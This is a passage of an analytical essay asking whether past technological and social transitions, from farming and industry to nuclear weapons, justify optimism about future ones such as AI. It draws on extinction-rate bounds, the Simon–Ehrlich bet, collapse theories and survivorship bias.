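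The best reply to Bostrom is that people choose which technologies to fund and which to leave alone, and sometimes foresee a dangerous one, so they do not draw blindly. For example, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024) warned about bacteria that scientists might one day build from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to eat them. The group, which included scientists who had been working towards mirror life, recommended that nobody create it unless new evidence shows that it would be safe. At the time, they thought the technology was at least a decade away.

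Societies also affect what a technology does after its invention. Bostrom accepts this, which is why his definition includes the words "by default". He thinks a black ball would devastate a world like the present one, where states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing great harm and cannot reliably cooperate to prevent shared disasters. A world with stronger policing and global institutions might survive the same technology, although a government with that much power could itself be dangerous.

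This reply gives people credit for skill only where somebody recognised a danger and did something about it, as happened with cars.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

A long record can be strong evidence for one conclusion but almost no evidence for another that sounds similar. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years.

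They assumed that the hazard rate, written μ, has been constant. The chance of surviving for t years is then

e^(−μt)

If the risk of human extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. "An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" concludes that any higher rate is almost certainly ruled out. A less strict test, which rejects every rate that gives less than a one in ten chance of surviving that long, lowers the limit to 1 in 87,000 a year. Counting from the start of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000. Correcting for the bias that only survivors can do the calculation changes the limits little in most of the paper's models.

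The method has a great advantage over adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards. It also covers natural hazards that nobody has thought of, because our ancestors were exposed to those too.

For the same reason, the limit does not apply to dangers that people create. The calculation works only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen over the whole period. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 of the 200,000 years, and the other 199,919 provide no information about them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that they can offer no similar guarantee for nuclear war, biological warfare or human-caused climate change.

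Applying their one-in-ten test to shorter records shows how quickly the reassurance disappears.

| Record | Length in years | Highest yearly risk that passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* has survived natural hazards | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Civilisation has existed somewhere | 10,000 | About 1 in 4,300 |
| Industrial society has lasted | 250 | About 1 in 110 |
| There has been no all-out nuclear war since the bomb | 81 | About 1 in 35 |

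These are upper limits, so the yearly chance of nuclear war may be lower than the 1 in 35 in the last row. The same caution applies to any formula that turns a short record without failures into a single estimate. For example, *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2022) works through a formula that divides 1 by three times the number of years without a failure. It gives about 2 in a million a year for natural extinction and about 4 in a thousand for nuclear weapons. The second figure is about two thousand times higher only because the nuclear record is shorter, since the formula uses no other information about either risk.

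Seth Baum's main objection is that the long record is also a poor guide to how natural hazards would affect a modern society. The harm from a disaster depends on the hazard, how many people it reaches, and how vulnerable they are. Asteroids probably strike about as often as they ever did, but people now live very differently. A solar storm strong enough to disable power grids would have done little harm to foragers. Civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 years, and we can learn little from most of that time about a society that depends on worldwide trade and electricity.

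Modern societies also have defences that foragers lacked, such as vaccines, food stores and telescopes that track asteroids. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ignored these improvements, which makes their limit more cautious. Their conclusion about extinction can therefore hold despite much of Baum's objection, because only a disaster that killed nearly everyone could prove it wrong. The objection is more serious for the continuity of civilisation, because foragers' survival through ice ages is no evidence that banks, hospitals and governments would survive them.

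How much this matters depends partly on whether survivors would rebuild. Bostrom and Ord expect they usually would, while Baum has been less optimistic. Nobody can settle the question from the 200,000-year record, because civilisation did not exist for most of that time.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The debate over whether the next transition will resemble earlier ones is now mainly about AI. In *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defended the view that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies that they can provide a road map. He and Sayash Kapoor first set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

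They separate inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. Progress can be very fast at the first step and slow at the others. Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained much only after they had learned, by trial and error, to redesign their buildings around production lines, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained them.

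Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so software cannot read it. Where mistakes have serious consequences, people have to test a system in small steps. The program AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve in a similar way, because developers could not let them crash millions of times on real roads. Since AI does good or harm mainly when people use it, the delay gives governments and companies time to respond.

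A "normal" technology can still have large effects. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares AI's scale with that of the industrial revolution. If the comparison is right, the similarities include harms. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay identifies inequality as a likely harm of AI, and a normal technology harmed the handloom weavers. A reader can fully accept the comparison and still doubt that the people who live through the transition will be better off.

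Gates (2026) now argues in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* that AI, unlike earlier technologies, could take over new jobs along with the old ones. He contrasts it with the American move from farm work to office work, which took several generations and created jobs that needed human minds. AI can see, hear, speak and reason, and Gates expects it to do physical work as well. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) quotes his claim that AI "for the first time can replace and even exceed human cognition", and reports an expectation of great change in law, medicine, software and other fields within about a decade. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, Gates predicts "far fewer" new jobs than exist today unless governments intervene.

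In Norton's terms, the two sides disagree about which fact made past transitions manageable. Narayanan and Kapoor think it was that people and institutions change slowly, which would still be true with better machines. Gates thinks it was the scarcity of human thinking, which a good enough machine would end. Both could be right, because AI might spread slowly for forty years and still leave many people without work at the end.

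The two sides also disagree about what will happen to displaced workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that automated tasks become cheap and that workers then move to tasks that remain valuable, including supervising AI. Gates replies that most of the new jobs will require skills that take years to learn, while the jobs most at risk are entry-level and mid-level.

### The evidence by late 2026

Gates's account of the past is largely correct. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) reports that farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900, 16% in 1945 and about 2% by the end of the century. Many farmers could therefore stay until they retired while their children found other work. Autor and colleagues estimate in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs of a kind that did not exist in 1940.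 But some earlier changes ruined people well within one working life, as the power loom ruined the handloom weavers.

The large job losses that Gates predicts had not appeared in national figures by late 2026. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, HRD America reported. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) put the layoffs that companies had blamed on AI since May 2023 at 208,000, while US employers normally lay off more than a million people a month. The effects are clearer in particular groups. Gates points to falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, though not among their older colleagues. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) found that call centres worldwide employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers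 who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, rather than to the better new jobs that optimists expect from past transitions.

None of this refutes a forecast about the next decade. A slow start would look the same whether AI ends up like electricity or replaces most human work, so the low unemployment rate is weak evidence for either outcome.

Evidence about the speed of adoption is mixed. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that occasional use is different from reorganising one's work. They later conceded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that people used to get access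 to a technology gradually, while new AI features now reach everyone at once.

Studies of output mostly support them. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, so some step between writing code and releasing a product was still slow. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk to historians that November, likewise called people's adoption of generative AI normal and even boring.

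Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction. They wrote in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because such events are partly random and good human forecasters are already close to the limit. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest between humans and AI systems, in September 2026. The tie could mean that both sides have reached a limit, or that AI is about to move ahead.

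AI that improves AI, a possibility Yudkowsky raised in 2008, is the greatest threat to the comparison with electricity. Narayanan now says the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives self-improving AI as an example. Past technologies can therefore guide expectations about AI only as long as no such discontinuity occurs, and they cannot show how long that will be. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in the 2025 guide that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved, though they think laws, institutions and the need for real-world testing would slow even a self-improving system.

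By late 2026 there was some evidence on each side. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict unseen text. It calculated that their error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. That is a sharp break in the trend, whether or not AI did the work that caused it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but see a growing gap between these and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly as the models improve.

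## Does human problem-solving explain the record well enough to project it?

In Norton's terms, optimists need a fact that made past transitions turn out well. Their best candidate is the human ability to solve problems. If that ability brought people through the transitions to farming and industry, and they still have it, then the record is evidence of a lasting cause, and the small number of cases matters much less.

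The success claim is strongest if past transitions went well because people solved the varied problems they faced. Someone who has watched a locksmith open three very different locks has good reason to expect success with a fourth, even one of an unfamiliar make, but would learn little about the next door from finding three doors unlocked.

### A search through 10⁶⁰ molecules

Jason Crawford makes a recent version of this case in *Problem-solving is fundamental to human nature* (2025), part of his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. He concedes that no trend lasts forever. Every oil field declines, and every technology approaches its limits. Growth continued because people kept moving on to something new, for example from the water wheel to the steam engine and then to the gas turbine. People usually discover a problem before they discover its solution, so a forecaster who counts only known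 solutions will always predict a halt. Crawford argues that, over the long run, such forecasters have done worse than people who trusted that a solution would turn up.

As evidence that this was not luck, he points to the range of problems people have solved. They have learned to navigate at sea, organise factories, clean drinking water, prevent diseases, predict the weather and make buildings that withstand earthquakes. One lucky find, such as coal, might explain rapid progress in one of these fields, but it could hardly explain progress in all of them.

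Crawford then explains that solutions keep turning up because simple parts can combine in an enormous number of ways. Chemists estimate that more than 10⁶⁰ small molecules are possible, while the largest databases list only about 10⁸. If every star in the observable universe had a planet with ten billion chemists, each testing a molecule every nanosecond, they would need more than a hundred billion years to test them all.

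But the possibilities are easier to search because a small change to a working molecule or genome often gives another that works. Evolution has relied on this for billions of years. People can search much faster because they can understand why something works. Crawford's example is a wine yeast called ML01. Winemakers used to add bacteria to turn sour malic acid into milder lactic acid, which was slow and unreliable. Genetic engineers identified the bacterial gene responsible and put it into yeast, along with a gene from another yeast, so that the yeast could convert the acid without bacteria. Crawford thinks nature would never have produced this yeast.

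The breadth of the record is the best part of this argument, because varied successes are better evidence of a general ability than similar ones. The size of the search space is weaker evidence, because a vast space may not contain the particular thing someone needs. The set of even numbers, for example, is infinite but doesn't contain 7. The 10⁶⁰ molecules also include undiscovered poisons and medicines, and a better search method finds both.

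Crawford's list also consists of problems that people solved. It shows that they can solve many kinds of problem, but not what share of problems they solve, or how quickly. To find that out, someone would have to list the problems people worried about in, say, 1900 and check what became of each.

### Luck has no memory

A run of good luck does not make later failure more likely if each outcome is independent. Crawford overlooks this when he contrasts problem-solving with luck. He writes that if the progress of the last few centuries was a windfall, pessimism is logical, because our luck is "bound to run out". Suppose that each transition succeeds or fails like the toss of a fair coin. Six successes in a row would have a probability of 1.6%, but the seventh transition would still have a 50% chance of success.

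Luck does run out in the sense that a constant risk of failure, repeated often enough, eventually produces one. If each transition has a 10% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next seven is about 52%. But that chance is the same for a society with no history at all and for a very skilful one that has reduced its risk to 10%.

Crawford's next point is sounder. He notes that most past centuries saw hardly any growth, so a typical century would be disappointing. Similarly, a golfer who has just played the best round of her life will probably have more ordinary luck next time and do worse. How pessimistic this should make us depends on what we are predicting. An average century would bring almost no economic growth, but humanity would survive it, as it has survived every century so far.

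Skill and luck can also both play a part. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were extremely good at solving problems, but Bostrom's urn analogy suggests it was still luck that the bomb turned out to be hard to make.

### Simon's prices and Deutsch's knowledge

The economist Julian Simon proposed a more specific mechanism in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981, revised in the 1990s). As populations and incomes grow, people want more of a material such as copper, and its price rises. The higher price gives inventors and mining companies a reason to look for new deposits and substitutes. Many fail, at their own expense, but eventually some succeed, and the price ends up lower than before the shortage. Simon concluded that shortages leave people better off than if the shortages had never happened. He considered the long fall in prices a basic fact that people could reasonably project into the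 future, not a run of luck.

Simon added that this works only if people have economic freedom and secure property. He compared North and South Korea, East and West Germany, and China and Taiwan. Each pair had similar cultures and birth rates when they separated and very different economies afterwards. The comparison is good evidence that institutions matter. It also makes human nature a less reliable basis for a forecast, because North Koreans presumably had as much natural ability to solve problems as South Koreans. Anyone projecting Simon's mechanism forward is also predicting that the right institutions will last.

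He also wrote that humans must create more than they use, since otherwise the species would have perished long ago. This argument fails too, because humans could have survived by creating only as much as they used. Foragers lasted for most of the history of *Homo sapiens* with almost no economic growth.

In an extract in Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, the physicist David Deutsch makes the more abstract claim that problems are soluble, meaning that the right knowledge would solve them. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker gives the claim's one exception, anything that would violate the laws of nature. He also quotes Deutsch's motto that problems are inevitable and solvable, and that their solutions create new problems.

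If Deutsch is right, people could solve any problem that physics allows them to solve, provided they had the necessary knowledge. But they may not have it when they need it. A cure for plague was physically possible in 1348, but nobody knew how to make one, so it couldn't help the people who caught the disease that year.

### A thousand dollars of metal

Simon offered to bet on his theory, and in 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to exhaust the planet's resources, accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put $200 on each. After ten years, Simon would pay them the difference if the metals cost more, adjusted for inflation, and they would pay him if the metals cost less.

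All five metals became cheaper. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by around 20%, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, which takes Simon's side, puts the fall in the basket's real price at 36%. The cheque was for more than 36% of $1,000 because it was in 1990 dollars, and US consumer prices had risen by about 58% over the decade.

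Simon and Ehrlich agreed the terms of their bet in advance, and Ehrlich chose the metals, so Simon could not pick only the cases that suited him. But the five metals count as one trial rather than five, because a single recession can lower the price of all of them.

Several researchers have since checked who would have won the bet in other periods. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated it for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The decade of the actual bet was one of the fifteen worst for him. HumanProgress made the same comparison up to 2019 but measured prices in hours of work, dividing the price of the metals by the hourly pay of industrial workers. On that measure, Simon would have won slightly more than half the time.

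| Study | Price measured in | Periods | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Inflation-adjusted dollars | 99 of ten years | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Inflation-adjusted dollars | 84 of twenty-five years | 40.5% |
| HumanProgress | Hours of work | 110 of ten years | 54.2% |
| HumanProgress | Hours of work, leaving out US war years | 73 of ten years | 69.9% |

The 99 periods overlap so much that they contain only about ten separate decades. A period that starts in 1950, for example, shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951. If each side had an even chance of winning each decade, Ehrlich would win at least six out of ten about 38% of the time. The results of Kiel and colleagues are therefore poor evidence that Ehrlich was right about scarcity, though they are good evidence that Simon could easily have lost.

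HumanProgress instead measures how much metal an hour's work buys. From 1900 to 2019, the price of the five metals rose about thirtyfold before adjusting for inflation, while hourly pay rose more than two hundredfold, so an hour's work came to buy nearly eight times as much metal. That is a large gain for workers, but most of it came from rising wages, and it could have happened even if the metals had become harder to mine. Leaving out the war years also helps Simon, because wars often push up metal prices, and a forecaster can't exclude future wars.

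Other choices also change the result. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, found that an index of 42 commodities was lower in 2024 than in 1980, which favours Simon. However, research with the same data suggests a modest upward trend since 1950. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, analysed the bet as a financial trade and concluded that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he builds his basket carefully. Our World in Data found a roughly even split when it treated each metal as a separate bet.

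Hannah Ritchie, who wrote the Our World in Data article, still sides with Simon, for a better reason than the bet. Real prices of the five metals have changed little since 1900, although annual production has grown 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. If the metals had been running out, that growth should have driven prices up sharply.

Simon's win in a single bet is therefore modest evidence for his theory. Suppose the basket gets cheaper in half of all decades if Simon is right, and in a quarter of them if Ehrlich is. The win is then twice as likely under Simon's theory as under Ehrlich's, so someone who gave each theory a 50% chance should now give Simon's 67%. Simon seems to have understood this, since Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* reports that he always admitted he could lose.

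Ehrlich was unimpressed by the result. Donella Meadows quotes him comparing Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and reports that things are going well as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich called metal prices a minor point and worried more about the planet's ability to absorb the damage people do to it. The comparison is unfair to Simon in one respect, because it assumes the coming disaster that Ehrlich had to prove. But the bet did cover only goods with a market price.

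Simon later offered a broader bet in *Resources and Population* (1996). He would stake a week's or a month's pay that any trend in material human welfare would improve, in any country and by any year the other side chose. He had already turned down a second bet that Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed in 1995. Kirchner reports that the indicators in that bet have since given mixed results, while the measures of human welfare that Simon preferred have improved considerably.

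### 154 downturns

Prehistory offers a different kind of test, because archaeologists can compare many societies that suffered setbacks. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) combined studies of 16 regions from the Arctic to the tropics, covering 30,000 years, to test whether populations that had been through more setbacks coped better with later ones.

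Riris and colleagues used radiocarbon dates because there are no censuses for most of this time. If archaeologists have found many charred seeds and bones from a certain century, more people were probably living there then. The researchers fitted a steady growth curve to each region's dates and found 154 downturns, periods when activity fell clearly below the curve. For each downturn, they measured resistance, meaning how little activity fell, and resilience, meaning how much of the loss people had made up by the end.

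Resistance and resilience were both higher where downturns were more frequent. Frequency accounted for about 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience, and no other factor tested improved the prediction enough to keep. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. Riris and colleagues suggest that farming made people more vulnerable to setbacks but also, through repeated exposure, better at coping with them.

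The optimist needs evidence like this, of an ability that grows with use. But the study's measure of frequency may have produced part of the result. It divides a downturn's place in its region's sequence by the downturn's length in years. A region's third downturn therefore scores 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 6 if it lasted 500. Short downturns probably also tend to be shallow, because activity has less time to fall. If so, frequency and resistance would be correlated even if nobody had learned anything.

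Riris and colleagues also left out studies that found no downturns, so they could not compare these populations with any that had avoided them. They had no clear evidence of a cause for 65 of the 154 downturns. They speculate that hard times taught people more about their land and strengthened the networks through which they shared knowledge, but radiocarbon dates cannot show this.

Recovery was also slow. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 86% ended before activity had returned to its earlier level. Many people lived their whole lives in a downturn. The study therefore supports the optimist's view of populations over centuries, and of shocks such as drought that left survivors to learn from them.

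### What the next solution costs

Problem-solving can also weaken a society. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies deal with problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, specialists and public works, all of which take resources to support. People tend to adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first, so later ones cost more and achieve less.

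Suppose that each new layer of administration consumes 10 tonnes of a kingdom's grain a year. The first layer prevents losses of 40 tonnes, the second 20, the third 10 and the fourth 5. The third saves only as much as it consumes, and the fourth consumes twice what it saves. A kingdom that keeps adding layers has less and less in reserve when a bad harvest or an invasion comes, and its farmers may eventually be better off without the kingdom.

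Tainter's best-known example is Rome. At first, plunder paid for its conquests. Once the empire stopped expanding, it had to defend long frontiers mainly with taxes on farming. Emperors put less silver in the coins, and later enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and taxed farmers more heavily to pay for them. Each measure dealt with a real emergency and probably helped the empire last longer, but left it poorer when the next emergency came.

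This directly challenges Crawford, because in Tainter's account the Romans did solve their problems. Riris and colleagues mention a smaller case, the Norse settlers in Greenland, who protected themselves against crop failure by eating more seafood. But this narrow diet left them more vulnerable as the climate cooled.

Crawford would reply that a new technology can start a new curve. Coal and oil gave industrial societies far more energy than Roman farmers could have produced, enough to support much more complexity. Tainter agreed that a new energy source can postpone the problem, but he and Crawford disagree about how safe it is to count on the next one.

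Homer-Dixon (1995), in *The Ingenuity Gap*, asked a related question about poor countries running short of farmland, forests and water. He defined ingenuity as ideas applied to practical problems, and compared how much of it a society needs with how much it supplies. A society has an ingenuity gap if the need grows faster than the supply.

The need grows because shortages make one another worse. A country that loses its forests also loses soil, which washes into reservoirs and damages fisheries downstream. The supply may grow too, since Homer-Dixon accepts Simon's point that rising prices encourage invention. But nobody owns the oceans or the rainfall, so their decline may not raise prices until it is well advanced. Poor countries also lack money and trained people. In 1980 sub-Saharan Africa had about 45 research scientists and engineers per million people, compared with 2,900 in developed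 countries. And scientists cannot always hurry a discovery that depends on several others being made first.

A shortage can even reduce the supply of ingenuity. When there is less to go round, small, well-organised groups fight harder for their share, and they often block the reforms that would relieve the shortage. A country in this position may spiral into crisis and decline.

The theory's weakness is that Homer-Dixon, as he admitted, had no way to measure ingenuity. Without a measure, people can recognise an ingenuity gap only after a society has failed to solve its problem, and they can then explain any failure as a lack of ingenuity. He also expected gaps in particular countries rather than worldwide, so his theory and Simon's global averages could both be correct, with most of the world growing richer while some societies fall apart.

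### Finding the answer in time

Simon's mechanism and Deutsch's claim both leave out how long a solution takes, which matters when the damage can become irreversible first. Suppose that people need an average of 20 years to solve a certain kind of problem and have an average of 60 years before the damage becomes irreversible. If each event has a constant chance of happening per year, the chance that the solution comes first is 60 ÷ (20 + 60), or 75%.

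Now suppose technology changes three times as fast, so that people have only 20 years on average. Their chance of solving a problem in time falls from 75% to 50%, even though they are as good at solving problems as ever. A record from slower centuries would therefore overstate their chances. Even at 75%, the chance of solving ten such problems in a row is only about 6%.

The optimist can answer that people also solve problems faster now. There are more scientists, who have better instruments and share results within hours. The first approved Covid-19 vaccines were in use within a year of the virus's discovery, while earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. If solutions also arrive three times as fast, the chance in the model returns to 75%. The forecast depends on whether problems or solutions speed up more, which a list of past successes does not show.

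A solution can also come in time for a society but too late for many of its members. More than a million people had died of Covid-19 before the vaccines were ready, and higher wages came too late for the handloom weavers.

### Errors that people survive

People solved most past problems partly by trial and error, which works when enough people survive the errors to learn from them. In Simon's description, inventors and mining companies fail "at cost to themselves", and everyone else benefits when one succeeds. A company that digs in the wrong place loses its money, and its competitors learn to dig elsewhere. Car crashes killed many people, but other drivers and engineers survived to learn from each one.

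The same method fails if a single error can destroy the society using it. A deadly engineered virus released from a laboratory could kill people outside it, and there might be no second attempt. Past skill at correcting mistakes is weak evidence that people could manage this kind of risk, because they acquired that skill from mistakes they could survive. Homer-Dixon made a similar point about waiting for shortages to prompt inventions. If that strategy turns out to be wrong, the soil and forests may already be beyond repair, so he recommended preventing shortages instead.

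In reply, Crawford makes the good point that intelligence reduces the need for damaging errors. The engineers who made the yeast ML01 did not have to ruin millions of barrels of wine to find the right gene. People can test an aircraft in a wind tunnel or a drug on cells, and they sometimes recognise a danger before anyone has created it, as biologists did with mirror life. Simon likewise wrote that people who warn of real trouble help prevent it.

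Optimism about a dangerous transition depends on this ability to foresee problems. But it is narrower than general problem-solving, and most of the successes on Crawford's list provide little evidence of it. The relevant cases are those in which people recognised a severe danger early and avoided it on the first attempt.

### Problems with people in them

Many of the hardest problems in a transition are about getting people to cooperate. Homer-Dixon distinguishes technical ingenuity, which people apply to the physical world, from social ingenuity, which they apply to laws, markets and governments. He thinks technical ingenuity depends on social ingenuity, because inventors need schools, funding and courts that enforce contracts.

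Crawford treats both as searches. He points out that legal codes and moral philosophies are information too, so there are enormously many possible ones, and people have tried very few of them. That is a reasonable ground for hope, but a good law also has to be adopted, and people who would lose from a reform can organise against it even when everyone knows it would work.

The astronomer Martin Rees made the same distinction in a debate with Deutsch. According to the summary of *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015), Rees was optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics, while Deutsch held that all problems come from a lack of knowledge. Deutsch's view fits a case in which nobody knows how to reach an agreement, but it fits less well when governments know what agreement they need and each wants the others to pay for it.

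Optimists can point to cases in which people did cooperate. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is now slowly recovering. But only a few companies made most of those chemicals, and they were able to develop substitutes. Carbon dioxide comes from nearly every country and industry. Governments have been negotiating over it since the early 1990s, but the amount in the atmosphere is still rising, even though engineers already know how to generate electricity without emitting it.

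## What has dropped out of the historical record?

Only societies that survive a transition in some form can look back on it. This makes survivorship bias, or mistaking survivors for typical cases, hard to avoid when people forecast their future from their own past.

Suppose 1,000 societies each face five transitions, and failing any one ends the society. The table shows how many would remain if the chance of success were 80% each time, and how many if it were 50%.

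| Transitions faced | Societies left at 80% | Societies left at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 800 | 500 |
| 2 | 640 | 250 |
| 3 | 512 | 125 |
| 4 | 410 | 63 |
| 5 | 328 | 31 |

The second world is far more dangerous, but every survivor in both worlds has the same history of five successes in five attempts. A historian who studies only survivors is certain to find perfect records whatever the true success rate, so those records are no evidence of which world this is. Counting the survivors helps only if we also know how many societies there were at the start, because 328 survivors could remain from 1,000 societies with an 80% chance of success per attempt or from about 10,500 with a 50% chance.

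Ten cases picked at random from the starting list are better evidence than all 328 survivors. If the historian picks ten of the original thousand and learns that three survived, that result is about 90 times as probable at an 80% success rate as at a 50% rate.

A partial list can work too. Suppose that one failed society in ten leaves traces that archaeologists can find. At an 80% success rate, they would know of 328 survivors and about 67 failures, so survivors would make up 83% of the known cases. At 50%, they would know of 31 survivors and 97 failures, and the share would be 24%. Anyone with a rough idea of how often failures leave traces could tell these worlds apart. (Human extinction is a special case, because it would remove the historians as well as the records.)

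### Stock markets that closed

Financial researchers have studied this problem closely because investors lose money when they misjudge it. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) showed in *Survival* that leaving out failed companies can make it look as if taking more risk earns higher returns when it does not.

Suppose someone invests $100 in each of 100 risky companies. Half go bankrupt and the other half double in value, so the investor ends up with the original $10,000. But a database that lists only companies still trading would show fifty risky companies that all returned 100%. If safe companies returned nothing over the same period, risk would appear to earn a high reward. The greater the risk of bankruptcy, the higher the survivors' returns must be for the investor to break even.

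Societies that took great risks and survived could give the same impression. Their descendants would see a bold decision followed by wealth, and few people would be left to describe the societies that the same decision ruined.

Brown and colleagues found a related problem in research on stock splits, in which a company replaces each share with several cheaper ones. Researchers had noticed that share prices tend to rise before a split. But companies seldom split shares that have been falling, so a sample of splits mostly leaves those shares out, which is enough to explain the pattern. Requiring a general-purpose technology to be in wide use selects successes in the same way.

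*Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) uses share prices from 39 markets to examine how much survivorship matters for whole countries. Most earlier estimates of the long-run return on shares had used only American data, which showed a return of about 6% a year after inflation, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *A Century of Global Stock Markets*.

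Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, not counting dividends. That was the highest rate of the 39 countries compared, and the median for the others was 0.8%. Over 75 years, $1 grows to about $23.50 at the American rate and about $1.80 at the median rate. An investor who in 1921 expected a typical country to match the later American rate would have been badly disappointed.

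The median shows what to expect from a market chosen without knowing its future, but not what the average dollar earned, because it counts small markets as heavily as large ones. A country now entering a technological transition faces the same uncertainty about its future. Britain and the United States, the usual examples of successful industrialisation, are two of the countries where it worked out best.

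### Farmers who disappeared

Archaeologists have begun to recover some of the missing cases. Farming appears on every list of successful transitions, and world population grew enormously after it. Researchers long assumed that each farming region's population had also grown steadily.

A team that included the anthropologist Sean Downey tested this with 13,658 radiocarbon dates from European sites, as National Geographic (2013) reported. Like Riris and colleagues, they used the dates as a rough measure of population. They compared the dates from twelve regions with tens of thousands of simulated histories in which the population grew steadily, to see which rises and falls were too large to be sampling accidents.

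In ten of the twelve regions, the population rose well above the trend when farming arrived and later fell back. In Scotland and Ireland it fell well below the trend. Some regions lost 30% to 60% of their people. That loss is comparable to the Black Death's, but Downey told National Geographic that the decline took three to six centuries.

Archaeologists may be especially keen to date the first farms in a region, which would create a false peak at the start of the record. The researchers replied that most regions had more than one boom and bust. Their choice of regions is a harder problem, because they studied only major areas of settlement by early farmers in the Neolithic, or later Stone Age. A place where farming failed within a generation would not have qualified, so their list of failures leaves out some of the worst.

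The population declines did not match changes in the climate. If farming itself caused them, for instance by exhausting the soil or crowding people together, they were a delayed harm of the transition. Complexity Science Hub's *POPULATION HAS NOT ONLY GROWN* puts the decline in central Europe at 300 to 500 years after the first farmers settled, with some areas almost completely abandoned. Someone who judged farming two centuries after its arrival would therefore have called it a clear success. Industrial society is about 250 years old, so on the same timescale our judgment of it could still change.

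Kondor, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, used computer simulations to look for a cause. They divided a map of Europe into small cells, each with room for one farming village. Villages grew, and groups sometimes split off to settle elsewhere. In one version of the model, only the climate disturbed this growth. In the other, groups looking for land could also attack existing villages, and the winners sometimes went on to attack others.

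In the radiocarbon data, populations typically took about 500 years to swing from high to low. The climate version of the model produced much shorter and smaller swings, even when the researchers exaggerated the effect of the weather. The version with conflict came close to the real pattern. This makes conflict a plausible cause, but the model's design tended to make its effects large, because a defeated village disappeared completely. Kondor and colleagues acknowledge that many of the losers would really have fled and joined other villages.

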